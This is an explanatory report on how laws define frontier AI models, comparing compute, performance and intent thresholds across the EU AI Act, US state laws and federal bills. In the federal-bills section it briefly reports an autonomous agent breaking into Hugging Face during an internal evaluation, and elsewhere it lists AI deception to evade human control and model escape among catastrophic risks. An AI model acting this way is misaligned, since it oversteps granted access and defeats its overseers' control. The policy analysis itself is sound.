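# Defining dangerous AI models by design features, measured performance, or developer intent

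## What has to be decided when a law defines a dangerous AI model?

Governments have begun to place special duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Under the European Union's AI Act, these developers must test their models, reduce the severe risks they pose, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Because these duties apply to only a small number of models, the law must define which ones. Without a clear definition, developers cannot reliably comply and regulators cannot enforce the law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a vague definition leads cautious companies to follow rules that do not apply to them and other companies to break the rules unintentionally, and both end up in court over the scope of the law.

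Lawmakers can choose from three kinds of definition. A feature definition covers a model because of how its developer built it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, both set their threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training (Sexton 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). A performance definition covers a model because of what it achieves on tests. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least equal those of the most advanced models. Regulators may judge this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. An intent definition covers a model because of what its developer was trying to build. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop"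 a class of powerful models.

A knowledge standard is weaker than a test of intent because it depends on what the developer knew or should reasonably have expected, regardless of what the developer intended. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected" to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024 on common benchmarks. That clause combines a design feature, a level of performance and a standard of expectation. Real definitions often mix criteria in this way.

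### How developers make and change a model

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's prediction of the next token. This stage has historically used most of the computing.

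Fine-tuning is further training after pre-training, usually much shorter, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. It can turn a general predictor of text into a chatbot, a programmer or a specialist in one science. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that one round of fine-tuning on example answers used about 1% as much computing as Meta had spent on pre-training the 405-billion-parameter model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a larger share for its reasoning model R1, putting roughly 20% of the computing into training after pre-training.

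Distillation is a shortcut to a capable small model. The developer trains the small model on the outputs of a larger one, and some of the larger model's ability carries over. The law has to decide whether the computing used for the larger model counts towards the smaller one's total. The European Commission (2025) tells providers of general-purpose models in its guidelines that they need not count it.

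A finished model's abilities also depend on how people run it. With more inference compute, the computing power used to run the model, it can reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. With tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, it can carry out tasks it could otherwise only describe. Neither changes the model's parameters or adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none ties any duty to inference.

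### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

The usual estimate needs two numbers, the parameters P and the training tokens D. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

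C ≈ 6 × P × D

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The model would therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not covered by either state law.

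A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Erben and colleagues estimate that chips reach between 20% and 60% of their top speed in practice. At 40%, training the example model would take 10,000 H100s about five weeks.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a far more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, P in the formula should include only the active parameters. The two estimation methods agree less closely with each other, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues examined.

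The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that margin runs from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, which includes values on both sides of the European threshold. Even the definition that is easiest to measure therefore leaves some cases uncertain. This is tolerable as long as few models are close to the threshold. Legislators set thresholds in powers of ten, so a factor of 1.4 will usually not change whether a model is covered.

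### From arithmetic to danger

Legislators use compute to stand for capability, and capability to stand for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore calls compute a proxy for a proxy. It can mislead if compute doesn't reflect capability or if capability doesn't reflect risk.

It is well established that models trained with more compute predict text better, and better prediction has gone together with broader ability. But Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks and is unreliable for any single task, which is a problem if the concern is a single task, such as designing a pathogen. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a test of mathematical word problems, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models of this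 kind still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects, so the experiment weakens the link between compute and capability but does not eliminate it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a model able to help chemists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins. How much harm this capability causes depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. These factors change while the model stays the same. For example, a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous before the flaws are patched than afterwards.

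A law could limit risk directly instead of using stand-ins for it, as rules in other industries do, but it would be hard to find out whether a model complies. American aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch an equivalent for AI, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage with a model must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, notes that aviation regulators have empirical data and well-understood types of failure to work from, whereas AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen.

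Measurement gets harder as the thing being measured gets closer to actual danger. A developer can work out compute by multiplication before training begins. Measuring capability requires testing a model that already exists, and good tests are notoriously hard to design. Measuring risk requires forecasting what strangers will do with the model. Most of the disagreement over definitions is about how much accuracy about danger a lawmaker should give up for a number that people can check.

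### Filter, trigger or ban

The choice of metric depends partly on what the threshold is for. Koessler and colleagues argue that compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study and some precautions, and that capability thresholds should be the main trigger for safeguards, up to and including a pause. In their view, risk thresholds would ideally determine when safeguards are necessary, but risk estimates are still too unreliable for that, so for now risk thresholds should mainly help set the capability thresholds.

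Proposals for international treaties also use definitions to set what is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. It separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The strict limits on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four proposals would forbid the example model, and the other two would require a licence or monitoring.

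A definition can err by including harmless models or by missing dangerous ones, and which error is worse depends on what the definition is used for. It makes sense to set a filter wide, because including a harmless model only creates some extra work for the developer and the regulator, while a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no scrutiny. A trigger for safeguards has to be more accurate, since safeguards can be expensive, but it can be applied once there is a model to test. A ban on training can't rely on test scores, because the developer has to know that a run would be illegal before it starts, when no scores exist.

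This puts the treaty proposals at odds with Koessler and colleagues, who argue that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. They are right that compute is inaccurate, since a compute limit will forbid some harmless models. How much this matters depends on what could replace it. Anyone who wants to stop dangerous training runs before they start must use something measurable beforehand, and will have to accept a rule that also covers many harmless models.

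### Drift and evasion

A legal definition can drift out of date even when nobody is trying to evade it. A fixed compute threshold does so in two ways. Training runs keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more models, many of them ordinary by the standards of the day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold can do what once took far more compute, including some models that would have alarmed the people who wrote the law.

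Critics already complain that compute thresholds cover too many models. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it would burden smaller developers. Leading models now reach about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In Europe, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

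Successive versions of SB 1047 moved from protecting against under-inclusion to protecting against over-inclusion. The early draft covered a model that passed the compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that had, which would have kept efficient newcomers inside the law. The final version required a model to pass the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which would have let large models out as computing became cheaper.

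*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines how developers might deliberately evade a threshold by exploiting gaps in the way laws count compute. Evasion and drift require different remedies, even where the resulting models look alike. In the case of drift, a developer needs less compute because researchers have found a better method, and the regulator can respond by changing the threshold. That may achieve little against a developer who has arranged the work so that most of the compute does not count, so the regulator has to change the counting rules.

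### Five criteria for judging a definition

Five questions follow for any definition, whichever kind it is:

- Can the developer know before training whether the law will cover the model? Compute does well here. Erben and colleagues think developers can typically be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. For a ban on training this criterion is close to decisive.
- Can an outsider verify the answer? A regulator can compare the two estimates of compute, or seek usage records from cloud companies. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds, no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming the figures that developers report. For a treaty between rival states, that is a serious gap.
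- Does the definition track danger, or something that merely used to accompany danger?
- How does it age? The frontier moves, methods improve and society adapts, and these changes can call for moving a threshold in opposite directions.
- How cheaply can a developer evade it? The relevant cost includes lost ability as well as money. A developer who stays below a threshold by building a weaker and safer model has done roughly what the law was for. The worrying case is the developer who stays below it and gives up almost nothing.

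## How do current laws and bills draw the line?

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American law through the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. But three states have since written the figure into statute, and a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would make it federal law.

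### Two definitions in one executive order

The order's first definition described a dangerous kind of model, the "dual-use foundation model." Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (such as next-token prediction), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

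The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from exploiting these abilities, such as training it to refuse.

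This definition combined design features with performance. The performance part would have been hard to apply because the order set no score for "high levels of performance" and no limit on how much work an easy modification could take. The parameter minimum also excluded small models, no matter how dangerous they were.

For the actual reporting duties, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then a placeholder applied. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. (Because the order included integer operations too, a developer gained nothing by switching to whole numbers.)

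The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations and about seven hours to reach 10^23. The lower threshold therefore covered biological models that were tiny compared with general-purpose ones.

Companies also had to report large computing clusters, defined as machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them and a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At top speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The government would have known where someone could train a covered model, as well as who was training one.

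The reporting duty extended to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" these models, so that the government would learn of planned training runs as well as current ones. The order did not define intent, which left open whether a budget, a chip order or a public announcement would demonstrate it.

### What counts towards 10^26 in the state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) became law on September 29, 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act the same year, then replaced most of the text through the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

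The three laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, judging by the engrossed version of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

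A drawback of requiring generality is that all three laws would probably exclude a model trained only on genetic sequences, no matter how much compute went into it, because its training data is not broad. None of the three has an equivalent of the executive order's separate threshold for biological models.

The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws cover the model. Including later training in the count matters more as developers move a larger share of their compute into it.

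The counting rule does not mention failed experiments or the compute used for a larger model whose outputs trained a smaller, "distilled" one. New York's original act, as JD Supra describes it, covered a distilled model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no such clause.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Because the definition includes intended use, the law covers a developer while the training run is still in progress. The same clause seems to exempt a company that slightly modifies someone else's model, even one above 10^26, because the company has not used that much compute itself. This reading isn't certain, because the counting rule adds the compute for the original run to the compute for later modifications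 without specifying who must have used it.

Illinois leaves out "intends to use". Its definition covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, so it is less clear whether a developer halfway through a training run is covered. This makes little practical difference, because a developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, and by then the total training compute is known.

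The state laws use the dangers listed in the executive order to describe what developers must manage, not to decide which models the laws cover. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

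Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with compute as the filter and capability as the trigger, but under these laws each developer chooses its own capability thresholds. Because the laws define catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it can do everything on the list.

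### What the $500 million test adds

The state laws have a second tier for the "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This is an entity-based trigger, meaning a rule that applies because of the company's size or spending. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the second tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue.

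Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year.

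The revenue test also determines who can be fined. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions in investment but almost no sales could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and ignore its reporting duties, and neither state could impose those penalties.

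New York's original act would have handled this start-up differently. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a narrowing of the law. The two tests classify an established company the same way, but a new laboratory that spends heavily before it earns anything could meet only the original one.

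Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with danger. California's legislators knowingly accepted this tradeoff. They wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### The federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill uses the states' definition of a frontier model with small changes. It has two upper tiers of developer instead of one, and each depends on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent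 at least $10 billion. Very large developers would have to pay a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they are controlling catastrophic risk adequately.

These tests cover different companies from the states' test. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model and, over three years, has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI is large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. A company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years is large in all three states but not under the federal bill. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned $40 million falls outside both upper tiers, because the bill requires companies to meet both a spending and a revenue threshold, and this one meets only the first.

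The bill does contain a test of danger, at a later stage. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Because this power covers only models that meet the compute threshold, the Secretary could not use it against a model below 10^26 operations, however strong the evidence of danger.

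The July version would also have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since proposed a revised bill that would instead keep more protective state laws in force and override weaker ones, according to a November 19 summary described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revised text had not been released by November 26. If Congress takes that approach, developers may have to work with both state and federal definitions.

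The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It defines those systems using only financial thresholds. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers a system if the computing to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the revenue must come from that particular system, a newly released model would be exempt at first because it would have no revenue from the previous year.

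The incident that preceded the bill shows another gap. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The agent used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not have covered the prototype. Its definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing, which arguably rules out the break-in. The 10^26 definitions handle internal models better, because a model counts as soon as it has used that much compute, whether or not anyone outside the company can buy access to it.

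### Who may move the threshold

The executive order let the Secretary of Commerce raise or lower the compute threshold or replace it with another measure, and the Secretary was supposed to review it regularly. None of the state laws gives an official comparable power over the definition.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change them. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are largely the practical advantages of a compute threshold, so the review may well favour keeping it.

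New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do so starting in 2029. The New York office can also make rules to implement the state's act and add reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 figure.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and would have to take account of improvements in training methods.

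These instructions conflict. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut that to a third. The next model with the ability would need only 4 × 10^25 operations and would no longer be covered. The Under Secretary would have to consider this change but could not lower the threshold in response. The bill therefore lets the Under Secretary stop the law from covering more and more ordinary models, but only Congress could extend it to dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A power to move the threshold in both directions would address both problems.

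A 2025 Senate bill makes its definition harder to change. Its initial threshold is also 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but the change would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This protects developers from an official who wants to widen the law, but it also delays every correction until Congress votes.

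### Naming models one by one

A government can also restrict particular models without defining a class of dangerous ones. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. The Trump administration lifted the controls around the end of that month. Lau and colleagues write that the standoff had "rippling effects" on AI politics in Washington and abroad.

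Naming specific models avoids several problems with a general definition. Officials can act on whatever evidence they have about a model, including test results and incidents, without translating it into a number. A developer cannot avoid coverage by making the training run slightly smaller, and harmless models are covered only if somebody lists them by mistake.

Officials can list a model only once they know it exists and have reason to worry about it, which may be after its release. Other developers learn little from the list about whether their next model will be added, so they cannot plan around the rule. Each successor also needs a new entry unless the list covers modified versions, in which case the government has to define what counts as one.

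The administration's voluntary 2026 scheme sets no compute threshold and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Such discretion suits an emergency better than it suits the routine duties in the state laws, which companies have to budget and hire for in advance.

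The table sorts the general definitions by what they measure. Under intent, it includes wording that determines which developers have duties, even when the definition of the model does not depend on intent.

| Instrument | Design feature | Performance | Intent | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (revoked) | Broad data, tens of billions of parameters | High performance at seriously risky tasks | "Demonstrating an intent to develop" | None |
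| Executive Order 14110, placeholder (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Same reporting duty | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, general-purpose | None | "Intends to use" the compute | $500 million annual revenue for the upper tier |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | None | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None | None | Same as California |
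| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 operations, general-purpose | None | None | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months for two upper tiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of training compute | None | None | $500 million annual revenue from the system |

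## Which design features can be listed, and why is training compute the usual one?

The California, New York and Illinois laws all identify models by the amount of computing used to train them. Legislators could have listed other design features, such as the number of parameters, the training data, the architecture or training method, or how far a model can act without a person directing it. Some of these are easy to count but only loosely related to danger, while others are more closely related but nobody has found a good way to write them into a statute.

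### Parameters, data, architecture and autonomy

Parameters are the easiest feature to count, and models with more of them tend to be more capable. But developers can change the count without changing much else, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a detailed defence of compute thresholds. A mixture-of-experts design adds parameters without necessarily adding ability. Pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little, can shrink a model without weakening it.

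The parameter count also doesn't reflect how long a model trained. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover BLOOM and exempt Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 3 8B used almost twice as much training compute and is the better model.

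A threshold on the amount of training data could capture a tiny model trained on a great deal of text. Data quality also matters, but there is no standard way to measure it. To judge it, a regulator would have to inspect the data, which developers guard closely.

The type of data can point to a particular danger. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, so the Biden order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, finds that this threshold was both too broad and too narrow. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also face only the general threshold of 10^26 by keeping biological data just under half of the total.

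If a developer had trained a model with 10^25 operations and spent 49% of them on biological sequences, the biological training alone would have been 49 times the lower threshold, but the developer would not have had to report the model. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted to proteins, that can work with biological sequences although most of their training data was of other kinds.

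Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities depend more on data quality, and researchers have not established how those abilities improve with scale.

Architecture is harder still to regulate. Heim and Koessler say that, for a given amount of compute, the choice of architecture and training algorithm has historically affected capability far less than compute itself. Architecture also involves many choices that interact, so there is no single scale on which to set a threshold. For example, a certain number of layers may work well at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) and badly at another. Hooker stresses the rare cases in which architecture did matter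 greatly, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which changed what a given amount of compute could achieve. A law that listed transformers would not cover whatever architecture replaces them.

Much of a model's autonomy often comes from the software around it, such as a loop that lets it plan, use tools and check the results. The same model can only answer questions in one product but act as an agent in another, so an inspector who examined only the model might not find autonomy.

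Heim and Koessler rate the possible metrics in a preliminary table. Their ratings for the main design features are:

| Feature | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
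| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |

Even defenders of training compute rate it only "medium" for tracking risk, the same as data. They still favor compute because it is easier to measure, harder to circumvent and easier for outsiders to verify.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and how accurately a model predicts text. Models that predict text more accurately also tend to be more broadly capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures affect more of them.

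They also argue that a regulator can use the developer's advance estimate of compute to require protection against theft before training starts. Cloud companies, they add, can confirm a customer's compute use without seeing the model's architecture or data, so checking the figure need not reveal trade secrets.

Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming rental prices they admit are optimistic. A high compute threshold therefore spares most small companies without the law having to define a small company. This advantage shrinks over time because a dollar buys more computing, about twice as much every two years according to an estimate they cite.

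They also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability it measures, but cutting training compute will generally produce a weaker model. This holds only for a fixed training method, since a developer with a better method can cut compute without weakening the model.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning added at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. DeepSeek's R1 has since exceeded that share, so the state laws' approach of counting both stages seems better on this point. But Heim and Koessler's practical concern still applies, because many companies fine-tune the same model, and it would be a burden to recalculate the total and repeat the tests for every version.

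Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. They therefore recommend, as do Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, using compute to filter models and capability to trigger safeguards. The EU's AI Act partly follows this design, because a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

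Other laws use crude numbers in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. This threshold helps regulators decide which platforms to examine, though having many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful. But Heim and Koessler would leave compute out of most AI rules. A biased hiring system discriminates however little compute was used to train it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

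### Does compute still predict capability?

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote her essay, argues that the relationship between compute and capability changes too fast for any fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. She credits better data, fine-tuning, distillation and other techniques that add little to training compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's 2024 summary of her argument for policymakers, warns that a threshold may also encourage developers to keep training compute below it instead of managing the risk.

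The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks, because it sorts models by parameters, and a model with few parameters may have used a lot of compute. But some of Hooker's examples still hold when models are compared by training compute. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of that.

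Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably forecast only how well a model predicts text. Some practical abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly smoothly with compute, but others have improved erratically, and many of the published relationships are based on fewer than 100 models. Governments cannot derive a compute threshold from a dangerous ability unless someone can forecast the amount of compute at which it will appear. She says no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

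Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They serve as a filter, which can rely on a loose relationship as long as closer tests follow. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

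Hooker and her critics are mostly talking about different models. Hooker's evidence shows that a small model can match an older large one, and her examples all fall well below 10^25 FLOP. Her critics care about the first model to acquire a new ability. Her evidence is therefore only a weak objection to a compute threshold in a law meant to give the government early warning of dangers nobody has seen yet. But she is right that a fixed threshold will fail if the law is meant to cover every model with a known dangerous ability, because models trained with less compute will acquire the ability later.

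A newer form of the objection also challenges the threshold's use as an early warning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing at the time of use, called inference compute, could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. It also argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because performance levels off until researchers find ways to improve it further. A threshold that counted inference compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer built it, so it would lose much of the simplicity that makes a training threshold attractive.

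### Where to set the number

Heim and Koessler describe thresholds set above, at, or below the frontier. In 2024, when they wrote, the executive order's threshold of 10^26 was above the training compute of every officially reported model, so it applied only to future models, whose abilities were the hardest to predict. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was at the frontier and covered models such as GPT-4 that might already show warning signs. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wider margin of safety but would also have burdened the developers of many models that later turned out to be harmless.

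The frontier has since moved to about 10^27 FLOP. The 10^26 threshold is now at the frontier, roughly where 10^25 was in 2024, and 10^25 is below it. American legislators kept the 10^26 threshold, which at one time no existing model had reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI had already used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 by the time California adopted the threshold in September 2025.

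Whichever position legislators choose, Heim and Koessler say the threshold should be based on what the finished product can do, after fine-tuning and with its tools. They cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Better techniques may also arrive after the law passes, so they suggest a roughly tenfold safety margin. A regulator worried about what people can do today with a model trained using 10^26 operations would set the threshold at 10^25.

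This tenfold margin is large enough only if later improvements don't let a model skip several generations of scaling. Heim and Koessler expected that they wouldn't, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models.

### How many models would a fixed threshold cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects how much compute developers will use for training, then divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). The number of models added each year also grows, so the regulator's workload would rise faster each year.

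Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment in the biggest computing cluster, hardware performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024, and adjusts for how many developers keep up with the leader.

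The two methods roughly agree on how many models will be above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median of 24 and a 90% range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI projects about 30, with about 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. For 10^25 FLOP, the paper gives a median of 77 and a range of 51 to 119.

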